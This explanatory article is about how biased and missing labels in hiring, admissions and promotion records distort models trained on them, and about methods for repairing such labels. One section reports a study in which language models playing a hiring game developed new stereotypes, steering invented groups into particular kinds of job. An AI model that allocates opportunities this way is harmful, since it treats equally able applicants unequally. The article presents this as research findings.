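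Greenwald and Pettigrew read hiring audits in a similar way, seeing an employer who ignores a Black applicant as usually withholding help rather than acting aggressively. They note that the audits don't systematically report hiring managers' race, so it is uncertain whether managers were favouring their own group. Direct tests of such favouritism are scarce in the wider research too. Of 1,351 tests of how contact between groups affects their relations, none measured favourable attitudes towards people's own group as an outcome.

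Even if Greenwald and Pettigrew are right about the motive, we still wouldn't know which labels are wrong. When an employer doesn't call back a qualified applicant, that is a false negative label whether the employer disliked the applicant or favoured someone else. Greenwald and Pettigrew open with a manager who must rate two employees, Sylvia and Robert, whose equally good work falls between "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations". The manager's daughter goes to school with Sylvia's, and Sylvia gets the higher rating. The motive is favouritism, but if work of that standard deserves "exceeds expectations", Sylvia's rating is correct and the error is in Robert's.

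### A neutral baseline for exam grades

Feld and colleagues found a setting where they could measure favouritism and hostility separately. In June 2012, at Maastricht University's business school in the Netherlands, they told students in the first three rows of each exam block to write only their ID numbers on their papers, while the other students wrote their names as usual. The exams office had assigned desks by ID number, so the choice of students was effectively random. The sample was 1,495 exams and 42 graders. Many of the students and staff were German or Dutch.

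The nameless exams provide a baseline that audits lack. If graders give German students higher marks when they can see the names, they are favouring Germans, and if they give lower marks, they are penalising them. Other features of German students' exams, such as handwriting or the style of their English, are present in both sets, so they don't affect the comparison.

Students of the grader's own nationality scored 0.165 standard deviations higher when their names were visible, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Students of other nationalities did no worse then, and if anything very slightly better, so the whole nationality gap was favouritism. The effects of sharing the grader's gender were small and not statistically significant.

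Dutch graders seemed to favour their compatriots more than German graders favoured theirs, although the difference could be due to chance. Dutch students at the school had lower grades on average and a reputation for working less hard, so a Dutch grader who used names to guess at ability would have marked them down. This is evidence against guessing at ability as the explanation for the favouritism.

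The method depends on graders treating nameless exams neutrally. Feld and colleagues report that four of the 33 graders who answered a survey said the missing names had annoyed them. If those four had marked the nameless exams harshly, all students whose names were shown would have looked favoured. Leaving out the four graders didn't change the main result.

A subtler problem is that graders might guess the nationality of students whose names are hidden. Suppose half the students share the grader's nationality, and the grader would give each of them 6 extra points and penalise nobody. The grader might add 3 points to a nameless exam, because there is an even chance that the student is a compatriot. Named compatriots would then score 3 points above the nameless exams and named foreigners 3 points below them, so the grader would wrongly appear to penalise foreigners.

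The results didn't look like that, since named foreigners scored no lower than the nameless students. Feld and colleagues also tested for the pattern that guessing would produce and call the evidence against it very strong, but for nationality the p-value was 0.053, which is closer to borderline. More usefully, they found that the estimate of favouritism stays statistically significant unless more than half the graders guess this way.

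### Neutral names in hiring

In a similar hiring study, *Indiscriminate Discrimination*, Jacquemet and Yannelis (2011) answered job advertisements in Chicago newspapers with three sets of fictitious résumés that were identical except for the names. One set had Anglo-Saxon names, one had African-American names, and one had invented foreign names whose origin most Americans couldn't identify. If employers were prejudiced against Black applicants in particular, the résumés with foreign names should have done better than those with African-American names.

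They didn't, at least not to a statistically significant degree. Résumés with Anglo-Saxon names got nearly 50% more callbacks than either of the other sets in the 2011 working paper, and nearly a third more in the published version of *Indiscriminate Discrimination*. The gap was larger in the Chicago suburbs, which are less ethnically mixed, than in the city. Jacquemet and Yannelis conclude that employers treat everyone outside the majority worse, rather than singling out one minority.

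If the foreign names are a neutral baseline, the whole gap is favouritism towards Anglo-Saxon names. If that baseline is also the standard for a correct decision, the wrong labels would be false positives in A. But a foreign name is a weaker baseline than a missing one. An employer might assume that the applicant speaks poor English or lacks a work permit, or might dislike foreigners. Employers who were equally hostile to Black and foreign applicants would produce the same results. Salamanca and Feld list one other hiring experiment with an unrecognisable comparison group, *Language Skills and Homophilous Hiring Discrimination* (Edo, Jacquemet and Yannelis, 2013), which varied gender as well as race.

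A résumé with no name would be closer to the Maastricht design, though employers may find it odd and reject it for that reason. Even a perfect baseline would show only how employers treat applicants whose group they don't know. If employers overlook a third of the good candidates among those applicants, a minority group that does no worse than the baseline still has many false negative labels in its hiring data.

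It is hard to see what an age-neutral résumé would look like. Every applicant has an age, which employers can estimate from graduation dates and career length. Researchers could leave the dates out, but an employer might take the omission as a sign that the applicant is old.

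## Records of real selection and the errors they hide

The invented applicants in an audit study never start work, so nobody finds out whether employers judged them correctly. A real applicant's work can show whether the employer was right, but only if the employer selects that applicant. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects false positive and false negative labels differently.

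Suppose a manager hires 50 of 200 applicants. Ten of the people hired can't do the job, and 20 of the people turned away could have done it well. The firm's record now contains 10 false positive labels and 20 false negative labels. A year later, the 10 weak hires have missed their sales targets, and the firm can correct their labels. The 20 good applicants work somewhere else, and the firm has learned nothing more about them. Correcting the record therefore removes the false positives but leaves all 20 false negatives.

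A model trained on that record will tend to reject applicants who resemble the 20, so next year's data won't reveal the mistake either. A model trained on the uncorrected false positives would select more people like the 10 weak hires, but the firm could see their poor results accumulate.

A firm finds its false positives only if it checks how its hires perform, though. In the data Cowgill studied, a bad hire kept a label of 1. The later rating also has to be fair. A supervisor who likes members of A may rate a weak hire from A as satisfactory. One who dislikes members of B may rate a good hire from B as poor, which adds a false negative label even though the hiring manager was right to hire that person.

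### Bias reversal

A firm that wants to train a model must decide how to treat the 150 applicants it never hired. It could leave them out and train on the performance of the 50 it hired, count all 150 as failures, or ignore performance and train the model to predict the manager's decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that this choice can determine whether a manager's bias against B makes the model less or more favorable to B.

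The manager in their model knows something that is missing from the data, such as how well each applicant came across in an interview. The manager uses the file and the interview to estimate each applicant's chance of doing the job well, and hires those whose estimate is above a cutoff, which is higher for B.

In a hypothetical example, applicants from groups A and B have identical files. In each group, a third interview badly, a third passably and a third well, and their chances of doing the job well are 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. The manager requires at least a 50% chance from members of A and at least a 70% chance from members of B, and so hires the passable and good interviewees from A but only the good ones from B. The table shows what a model would predict for an applicant with this file.

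| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good performance, from the people hired | 75% | 90% |
| Being hired | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and performing well, with everyone else counted as a failure | 50% | 30% |
| *True chance of performing well* | *60%* | *60%* |

The model trained on the performance of people who were hired favours B, because the biased manager hired only B's best interviewees. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models disfavour B, because they count the manager's rejections against the applicants.

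Favouritism towards A also leads to predictions that favour B. If the manager holds B to the 50% bar but sets a 20% bar for A, everyone from A gets hired. The weak hires lower A's predicted performance to 60%, compared with 75% for B.

Bias reversal doesn't make the model fair or accurate. In the table, the model overrates A by 15 points and B by 30. An employer using the model would favour B's applicants over equally good ones from A, and would hire some people from B whom an unbiased manager would have turned down after the interview. Rambachan and Roth prove only that as the manager's bar for B rises, the model's predictions for B rise or stay the same.

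The result also depends on conditions that many employers won't meet. The manager must have useful information that the model lacks. If the manager had judged these applicants on their files alone, the people hired with a given file would be typical of everyone with that file, and no reversal would occur. Members of B whose files fell between the two bars would be missing from the data, and the model's predictions about them would be guesses.

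The performance ratings must be unbiased too. If supervisors recorded one in six of B's good performers as poor, B's 90% would fall to 75% and the advantage would disappear. If they misrecorded a larger share, the model would favour A.

The theorem also assumes plenty of data. A very biased manager hires few members of B, so in practice the model's estimate for B may depend on a handful of people. The bias must take the form of a higher bar for B, and Rambachan and Roth say that other kinds of bias, such as stereotypes or noisier judgements about one group, may lead to different conclusions. If the model isn't given group membership, the result is certain only when other features reveal that membership perfectly.

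They tested the theorem on records of searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and deleted some searches to imitate different degrees of bias. Police bias has the opposite effect to hiring bias on who is selected, because biased officers search more Black people on weaker grounds. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model trained on the decision to search put more there. The test confirms that the mechanism works with real features and ordinary software, but the researchers created the bias themselves, so it isn't evidence that actual police or employers meet the theorem's conditions.

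### A program that copied an admissions panel

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its selection of applicants long before machine learning became common in hiring. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the case. A member of staff studied how colleagues chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

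The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

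Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The school had hoped the program would make selection more consistent, and it probably did. But the school judged the program by how often it agreed with the panel, so removing the bias would have made the program look worse.

The school offered places to roughly 70% of the people it interviewed. If the 60 applicants had done as well in interviews as the others, about 42 of them would have received offers each year. They never sat an exam at St George's, so the school couldn't detect the mistake from its exam results. Two senior lecturers brought it to light by reporting the program to the commission in December 1986.

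If the number of interviews was fixed, up to 60 other applicants a year got interviews they would otherwise have missed. The editorial doesn't mention them. Some of them presumably later studied at the school, so their exam results could have shown whether they were weaker than the other students.

The makeup of the student body did not reveal the problem either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little unless we know how many people from minorities applied.

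### Performance records that managers don't act on

A bad first judgement of someone's ability can persist after they get the job, even though evidence from their work should correct it. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) found this at a large North American retail chain. The study covered 29,809 management-track employees between 2009 and 2015. Every year, supervisors rated each employee's past performance and future potential as low, medium or high.

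Women got better performance ratings than men and were 7.4% more likely to get the top rating. But they were 12% more likely to get the lowest rating for potential and 28% less likely to get the highest. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for up to half of that gap.

A potential rating is a forecast, so Benson and colleagues could compare it with later outcomes. Among employees with the same two ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men the following year and were less likely to leave the company. Yet supervisors continued to give women lower potential ratings. A model trained to predict "high potential" from this company's files would learn that gap as a real difference between women and men, even though the same files contain evidence against it.

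The later performance ratings are also supervisors' opinions, which might have been too generous to women. Benson and colleagues think this is unlikely. Employees didn't see their ratings, so supervisors couldn't have used them to console women for missing a promotion. In a subsample of sales workers, women also did better on actual sales. And weak male performers left more often than weak female ones, which should have made the remaining men look better.

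Benson and colleagues conclude that the firm underestimated women. But their test compares women with men, so it would give the same result if the women's ratings were right and the men's were too high. Audit studies have the same ambiguity. Some of the paper's other evidence points to inflated ratings for men. Men were more likely than women to quit after being passed over for promotion, and supervisors, who knew this, seem to have given higher ratings for potential to people they feared losing. Benson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, some of the men's high ratings are false positive labels that supervisors gave for a reason unrelated to ability.

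The promotions themselves are easier to interpret. Benson and colleagues used changes in the number of openings to identify people who narrowly won promotion. Among them, the women later outperformed the men, so the company could have gained by promoting a few more women in place of the weakest men. When promotions are limited, promoting a weaker man in place of a stronger woman is both a wrong selection and a wrong rejection.

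The potential ratings still helped predict performance. In a simulation, ignoring both potential ratings and gender almost eliminated the promotion gap but lowered the average predicted performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings eliminated the gap and improved predicted performance.

### Why averages can hide favouritism

Researchers could use the same approach to test for false positives among other favoured groups, such as job applicants referred by employees, or "legacy" applicants to universities, usually the children of graduates. Mistakes in these applicants' favour are visible in principle, unlike wrong rejections, because there are records of people after they are selected.

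Comparing averages isn't enough. Suppose a university admits ordinary applicants who have at least a 70% chance of earning good grades, and their average chance is 80%. It also admits 100 legacy applicants, of whom 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have only a 50% chance. The legacy students' average is 82%, slightly higher than everyone else's, even though 20 of them fell below the 70% minimum for ordinary applicants. A researcher would have to compare the students who only just got in, as Benson and colleagues did with promotions.

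The opposite mistake is also possible. If most legacy applicants only slightly exceed the admission standard, their average will be lower than other students' even if the university holds everyone to that standard. Poor average results in a favoured group are therefore weak evidence of false positive labels.

### Interviewing people to find out about them

An employer can reduce the number of missing outcomes by selecting some people it is unsure about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examined what this would do at a large American company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company had interviewed only 5.4% of its 88,666 applicants, so about 84,000 had no recorded outcome.

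They compared the company's recruiters with two models. A standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploration model also added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, but the company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first and hardly any like the second. The exploration model ranks the second higher, because that applicant's true chance might be much higher than 10%. After each round, the interview results are added to the data, and the bonus shrinks as the model gets more data on that kind of applicant.

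| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees later hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploration model had no diversity target, but it chose them more often because the company had less evidence about applicants with similar files. Its estimated hiring rate is five percentage points below the standard model's but far above the recruiters'.

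The two models' hiring rates are estimates, because nobody used the models to choose real interviewees. For applicants the company never interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from interviewed applicants with similar files. This inference would be risky if the recruiters knew things that weren't in the data, but they never met the applicants and had largely the same information as the models.

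Li and colleagues also had a more direct way to learn about people whom recruiters usually reject. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Some applicants therefore got interviews only because a lenient recruiter read their files, and their outcomes would normally be missing. Among these borderline applicants, those whom the exploration model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is some of the best evidence from real records that recruiters' rejections include false negatives, at least by the company's own standard for hiring.

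The standard model learned from the outcomes of people who had been selected, which can produce bias reversal, yet it more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews. This doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth, who compare more biased managers with less biased ones and don't predict which group a model will favour overall. But two of their conditions also look doubtful here. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have had useful private information. And the label was whether the applicant was hired, which depended on a vote by the company's staff and on the applicant accepting the offer. Black and Hispanic people received under 5% of the jobs, about half their share of interviews. If bias among the voting staff caused some of that drop, the model learned that bias.

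Li and colleagues had performance and promotion records for only a small number of hires. Among these hires, both models' scores seemed more closely related to later success than scores from a model of the recruiters' choices. They treat this result as suggestive. An exploration model trained on a biased final vote would learn to predict who wins the vote, which might be different from who does the job well.

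### Four million applications to one vendor's models

Most employers don't publish data like these, and many buy their screening software from outside companies. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from one such vendor, pymetrics, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. A model then scored each applicant, and pymetrics normally recommended those who scored above 0.5.

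When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 90%, which passes the four-fifths guideline. When they checked each position separately, 10.62% of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 80% against Black applicants, with a gap too large to be luck. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, reports this as 26% of Black *applicants*, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

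Whether label errors could have caused these gaps depends on what the labels were. For each client, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. Nobody had judged the people in the negative examples to be unqualified. If 30% of the people in the database could do a particular job well, about 30% of the negative labels for that job would be false negatives.

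Those errors need not favour either group. Bias between groups could more easily enter through the positive examples, which the employer chose from people it had hired and kept. Good members of B whom its managers had rejected couldn't be among them, though some might appear as negatives among the random profiles. A weak employee hired through favouritism would count as a positive unless the employer left that person out.

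One can't tell from the recommendation rates whether any of this happened. Suppose a model recommends 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%) and 240 of 400 white applicants (60%). It may have wrongly rejected 30 Black applicants, wrongly recommended 60 white ones, or made some mistakes of both kinds. It may also have made neither mistake, because the two groups of real applicants, unlike those in an audit study, may differ in how well they suit the position.

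Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the models had recommended Black applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. This figure measures the gap, not the number of qualified people the models rejected. The researchers say they have no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models work.

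Even if a rejection were proven wrong, a bad label might not be the cause, because the games might measure some people's abilities poorly. Pymetrics also tries to remove group differences from its models before using them, so the final rates are an unreliable guide to the training labels.

The study also suggests that sharing a vendor can make false negatives last longer. If employers judge applicants separately, someone whom one firm wrongly rejects may do well at another, leaving a record of that success. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the largest audit study of American employers, which covered 108 firms.

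Applying more widely would lower an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. Each of 939 randomly chosen applicants received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 vendor models tested. But people don't apply for every kind of job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Stereotypes from correct labels

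Missing outcomes can produce unequal treatment even when every recorded label is correct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player is a consultant filling 40 vacancies in a fictional city. The jobs fall into four types, exemplified by doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant and learns whether that person succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

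Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players steered groups into particular kinds of job. Their index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly across the four kinds and 2 if each group gets only one kind. Choosing at random gives about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. Human players scored 0.84 and the leading language models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. The models matched groups to jobs differently from one run to the next, so they were mostly not relying on associations with the invented names.

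This can happen if a player hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, and then keeps choosing Tufa applicants for that kind of job until one fails. With a 90% success rate, there is a 43% chance that all ten vacancies of that kind will go to Tufa applicants, because the next eight hires must also succeed. The player then never learns that the Weki would have done just as well. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report on the game, describes this as a choice between trying something new and sticking with what has worked.

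The player also has no reason to change, because any way of filling the jobs produces 36 successes on average for the city. The unequal treatment therefore harms only the applicants.

In another version, each group was best at one kind of job, with success rates ranging from 75% to 90%. Wu and colleagues asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which group was best at each kind. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of vacancies to 80 didn't improve their accuracy.

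Within each family of models, newer and larger models steered groups more strongly than their predecessors. But the most recent models in the experiment date from 2025, and the much more capable ones that have since replaced them may behave differently. The game also gave the models very little information. In a similar task about resettling refugees, most models relied less on group membership when they also had each person's age and education.

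Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective change was a bonus for variety that shrank each time the player hired someone from the same group for the same kind of job. With it, most models spread the groups more evenly than random choice would have. Like the uncertainty bonus in the exploration model, it gave the player a reason to try people it had little information about. But it kept rewarding variety even after the player had enough information, and Wu and colleagues warn that it can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups' success rates differ.

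## Methods for repairing labels and what they get wrong

Trial hires and exploratory interviews are slow, so an employer may prefer to correct the record it already has. Several methods try this without new evidence about the applicants. They relabel members of B from "unqualified" to "qualified", relabel members of A the other way, change how much each record counts, or delete records that look wrong. Each method depends on an assumption about which errors the managers made.

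### Promoting and demoting in pairs

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call massaging. It promotes some members of B recorded as unqualified and demotes the same number of members of A recorded as qualified, until both groups have the same share of positive labels. The number of pairs is

M = d × n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B),

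where d is the gap between the groups' recorded rates, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes.

Their example has five men and five women applying for jobs. Employers accepted four of the men and two of the women, so d is 0.4 and M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, meaning one pair. They choose the pair using scores from a model trained on the record. The three rejected women score 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four accepted men score 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Massaging promotes the woman at 40% and demotes the man at 69%, leaving three men and three women accepted.

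The example also lists who is a native of the country. Employers had accepted five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives, the man at 69%. The woman who replaces him is a native, so after the repair all six natives are labeled as accepted and all four non-natives as rejected. Closing the gap between the sexes has widened the ethnic gap from 58 percentage points to 100.

Like the virtual-twin repair, massaging keeps the total number of positives constant. It picks borderline people because changing their labels reduces accuracy the least, not because their labels are the most likely to be wrong. Kamiran and Calders measure accuracy against the original labels rather than guess who was mislabelled, because they argue that a test built on such a guess would favour methods that make the same guess. In the Adult income data, a variant that duplicates and deletes borderline records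 cut a decision tree's gap in selection rates from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. These figures don't measure how many wrong labels the method corrects.

Matching the groups' totals can also miss errors. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi) gives a made-up dataset with two groups of 100 people, each with 40 truly qualified members. The record lists 55 people as qualified in the favoured group and 40 in the disfavoured group. The disfavoured group's total is right, but it includes ten unqualified people and leaves out ten qualified ones. Massaging would change eight pairs of labels, leaving 47 positives in the favoured group and 48 in the disfavoured group instead of 40 in each.

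Anchlia and Choi instead treat the true label as a hidden variable and estimate it for each person from the file, the group and the recorded label. They assume that the true label is independent of group, which means equal base rates. On synthetic data, the inferred labels were right 90% to 94% of the time. In one of these datasets, training on them raised a logistic regression's accuracy on the true labels from 61% to 72%, as high as training on the true labels. In COMPAS and Adult, the inferred labels agreed with the recorded ones about 98% and 97% of the time, so the method changed few labels. We can't tell whether those changes were correct, because nobody knows the true labels in these datasets.

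### Judging one group by the other's labels

FairLabel, the method of Sengamedu and Pham, has two parts, one for each direction of error. FairMin looks for false negatives in the minority group:

1. Train a model on the majority group's records only.
2. Use it to predict a label for each member of the minority group.
3. Where the record has "unqualified" and the model predicts "qualified", change the record to "qualified".
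4. Put the two groups' records back together.

FairMaj does the reverse. It trains on the minority group and changes a majority member's label from "qualified" to "unqualified" when the model predicts "unqualified". In both parts, the user can adjust the model's threshold until the groups' selection rates are about equal. Sengamedu and Pham run FairMin first and treat FairMaj as optional.

FairLabel was tested on three kinds of synthetic data with errors planted at a 20% rate. The baseline, a model trained on both groups together, also promoted members of the minority group. FairLabel's correct flip rate was 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for the baseline. Its error rate was also higher, at 20% compared with 11%. This error rate is labeled as missed flips in the results table, but according to the text, FairLabel makes incorrect flips slightly more often.

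The difference may be substantial. Suppose the correct flip rate is the share of wrong labels that the method corrects, and the second rate is the share of correct negatives that it wrongly changes to positive. In a minority group of 1,000 people, half of them qualified, wrongly labeling 20% of the qualified people as negative produces 100 false negatives alongside 500 correct negatives. FairLabel would then correct about 87 labels and introduce 100 new errors, while the baseline would correct 72 and introduce 57.

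On real data, Sengamedu and Pham could check only the ratio of the minority group's selection rate to the majority's. It rose from 0.31 to 0.67 in Adult, from 0.90 to 1.03 in German Credit and from 0.62 to 1.16 in COMPAS. A ratio above 1 means the model selects the minority group more often than the majority. The ratio can't show whether the right people were promoted, even when it is exactly 1.

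FairMin's main weakness is that it takes the majority's labels as the standard. Suppose half the applicants in each group have strong files and half have weak ones, and 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones are qualified. B's labels are correct, but managers have recorded 60% of A's unqualified members as qualified. As a result, 92% of A's strong applicants and 68% of its weak ones are labeled qualified, or 80% overall, compared with 50% of B. A model trained on A predicts "qualified" for everyone. If the user adjusts the threshold until the two groups' rates match, FairMin relabels 30 of every 100 members of B as qualified, and all 30 are unqualified.

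Sengamedu and Pham intend the correction for the minority to reflect the favours the majority received. This makes the treatment equal, but it also reproduces the majority's false positives in the minority's labels.

FairMaj has the opposite weakness. If A's labels are correct and managers have missed 60% of B's qualified members, B's recorded rate is 20%, and FairMaj demotes 30 qualified people for every 100 members of A. Running both parts doesn't necessarily help, because if FairMaj learns from labels that FairMin has already changed, it mostly learns A's standard and changes few of A's labels.

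### One record, three repairs

Suppose A and B each have 1,000 applicants with the same mix of files, and people with the same file are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. The record lists 400 members of A and 300 members of B as qualified. At least three histories fit these totals:

- Managers missed 100 of B's 400 qualified members, a flip rate of 25%.
- Managers passed 100 of A's 700 unqualified members, a flip rate of 14%.
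- Managers made 50 errors of each kind, and 350 people in each group are qualified.

The table shows what an applicant's true probability of being qualified must be to clear an employer's bar of 0.5. These values hold if errors are random within each group and the repair equalises the groups' recorded rates for every kind of file, by moving either one group to the other's rate or both to the midpoint.

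| Repair | Total recorded as qualified | Bar if only B's labels were wrong | Bar if only A's labels were wrong | Bar if both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | A 0.50, B 0.67 | A 0.42, B 0.50 | A 0.46, B 0.58 |
| Promote 100 members of B | 800 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Demote 100 members of A | 600 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Promote 50 and demote 50 | 700 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Promoting members of B applies A's standard to everyone, and demoting members of A applies B's. If managers had overlooked good members of B, demoting people in A closes the gap by making the employer equally strict with A. If managers had favoured A, promoting people in B makes the employer equally lenient with B. Changing 50 labels in each group, as massaging would here, limits the damage from guessing wrong about which error managers made, but it is not exactly right in either case.

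Every repair gives the two groups the same bar, so comparing their selection rates afterwards can't show whether the repair was the right one. In this idealised case, the choice of repair doesn't affect who gets hired when the number of places is fixed, because every repair leaves the applicants in the same order. The direction of the repair matters when the employer hires everyone above a bar or uses the record to decide how many people to hire.

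A newer method changes labels in both groups but stops before their rates are equal. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, allow each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 5% of that rate, which means 33 promotions and 33 demotions in the example above. They choose whose labels to flip based on how uncertain the model is about a person, how much that person's label differs from those of people with similar files, and how a flip would affect the gap between the groups.

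They tested it on a million bank account applications, about 1.15% of them fraudulent, after adding errors to the labels of applicants aged 50 and over. With 5% of labels flipped in both directions, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.874, against 0.813 for an earlier method called Fair-OBNC. With 20% flipped, the figures were 0.799 and 0.752. But before adding any errors, they had shuffled the applicants' ages at random, which made the true fraud rates of the two age groups practically equal and so ensured that the data met the repair's assumption of equal base rates. Because nearly all the applications were honest, the flips also created roughly 86 false fraud labels for every fraud they hid. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the repair would work on a record whose main fault is missing positives.

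### Changing weights instead of labels

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) presents a method that leaves every label as it is and changes how much each record counts in training. To achieve demographic parity, the method starts with equal weights, trains a model and compares B's selection rate with the overall rate. If B's rate is too low, it gives more weight to B's positives and less to B's negatives, then retrains, repeating these steps until the rates match. If the employer names only B as a protected group, the method leaves A's weights alone and so treats A's labels as the standard, as FairMin does.

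Kamiran and Calders had already proposed a simpler formula that adjusts the weights of both groups. In their ten-applicant example, an accepted woman counts as 1.5 people, a rejected woman as 0.67 and an accepted man as 0.75. The only rejected man counts as two people, so everything the model learns about rejected men comes from him.

Jiang and Nachum prove that their weights recover the true labels if the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness rule and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, the second assumption means that the managers' bias multiplies every group B applicant's odds of being labeled qualified by the same factor. If managers halve those odds, an applicant with a 90% chance of being qualified has an 82% chance of being labeled qualified, and one with a 50% chance has a 33% chance. Counting B's positive labels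 twice as heavily as its negative ones restores the original 90% and 50%.

Random false negatives violate this assumption, and no single weight corrects them for both strong and average applicants. The reweighing that Favier and colleagues examined has the same limitation.

The first assumption matters more, because for demographic parity it means equal base rates. If 40% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified and the record is accurate, the method still raises B's predictions until the selection rates match.

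Jiang and Nachum's method had its clearest success on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then gave the method the true share of 2s, about 10%. The resulting model was 96.2% accurate, compared with 88.2% for a model trained on the altered labels and 97.9% for one trained on the correct labels. An employer would not know the true share of applicants who are qualified.

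The models were scored against the recorded labels on the usual fairness datasets. In the Adult dataset, the demographic parity violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. In data on crime rates in US communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. That is a very bad trade-off if the crime labels were accurate, but if they were biased, the higher error rate might partly reflect successful corrections.

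### Removing records that look wrong

Confident learning deletes records whose labels look wrong instead of changing them. A model estimates each person's chance of having a positive label. The method removes the records of people labeled unqualified whose estimates are above the average for people labeled qualified, and of people labeled qualified whose estimates are below the average for people labeled unqualified.

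A low rating can mean that a label is wrong or that the person is unusual. Suppose most qualified applicants in A have worked without a break, while many qualified applicants in B returned after several years at home. If A supplies most of the data, the model learns to rate people with career breaks lower. It then gives a qualified returner from B a low rating, and confident learning deletes one of the few correct records showing that returners can do the job.

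In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) tested ordinary confident learning on 10,000 synthetic people, 70% of them in the majority group. They set a 40% false negative rate in the minority, a 20% false positive rate in the majority and 5% rates for the other errors. Different features predicted qualification in each group. The method deleted many true positives in the minority, and that group's remaining labels had a higher false negative rate than if it had deleted records at random.

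Their solution is to train a separate model for each group and compare people only with others in their own group. This found more of the planted errors in both groups. They also tried it on real social media posts that had two labels, one from a single question about whether the post was hate speech and a more careful one from eight questions. Training separate models for posts about young adults and posts about seniors caught more of the errors than ordinary confident learning did, and a similar share of its deletions were correct.

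Separate models can't correct errors that follow a pattern within a group. If managers reject every member of B from a little-known university, the model for B learns to classify such people as unqualified and doesn't flag the rejections as errors. Li and colleagues leave errors that depend on other features to future work.

In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang and colleagues also train one model on each group, but they use both models to judge everyone and delete a record if either model flags it. To avoid deleting unusual people's records, they reduce the influence of very confident predictions on the cutoff, which keeps more low-rated records. On synthetic data with 40% of labels flipped in both directions, this change cut the error rate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

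The table shows their results on real datasets after they flipped 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and left the other group's labels unchanged. Each cell gives the error rate, followed by the gap in true positive rates in percentage points.

| Dataset | Pruning with two models | Ordinary confident learning | Jiang and Nachum's reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
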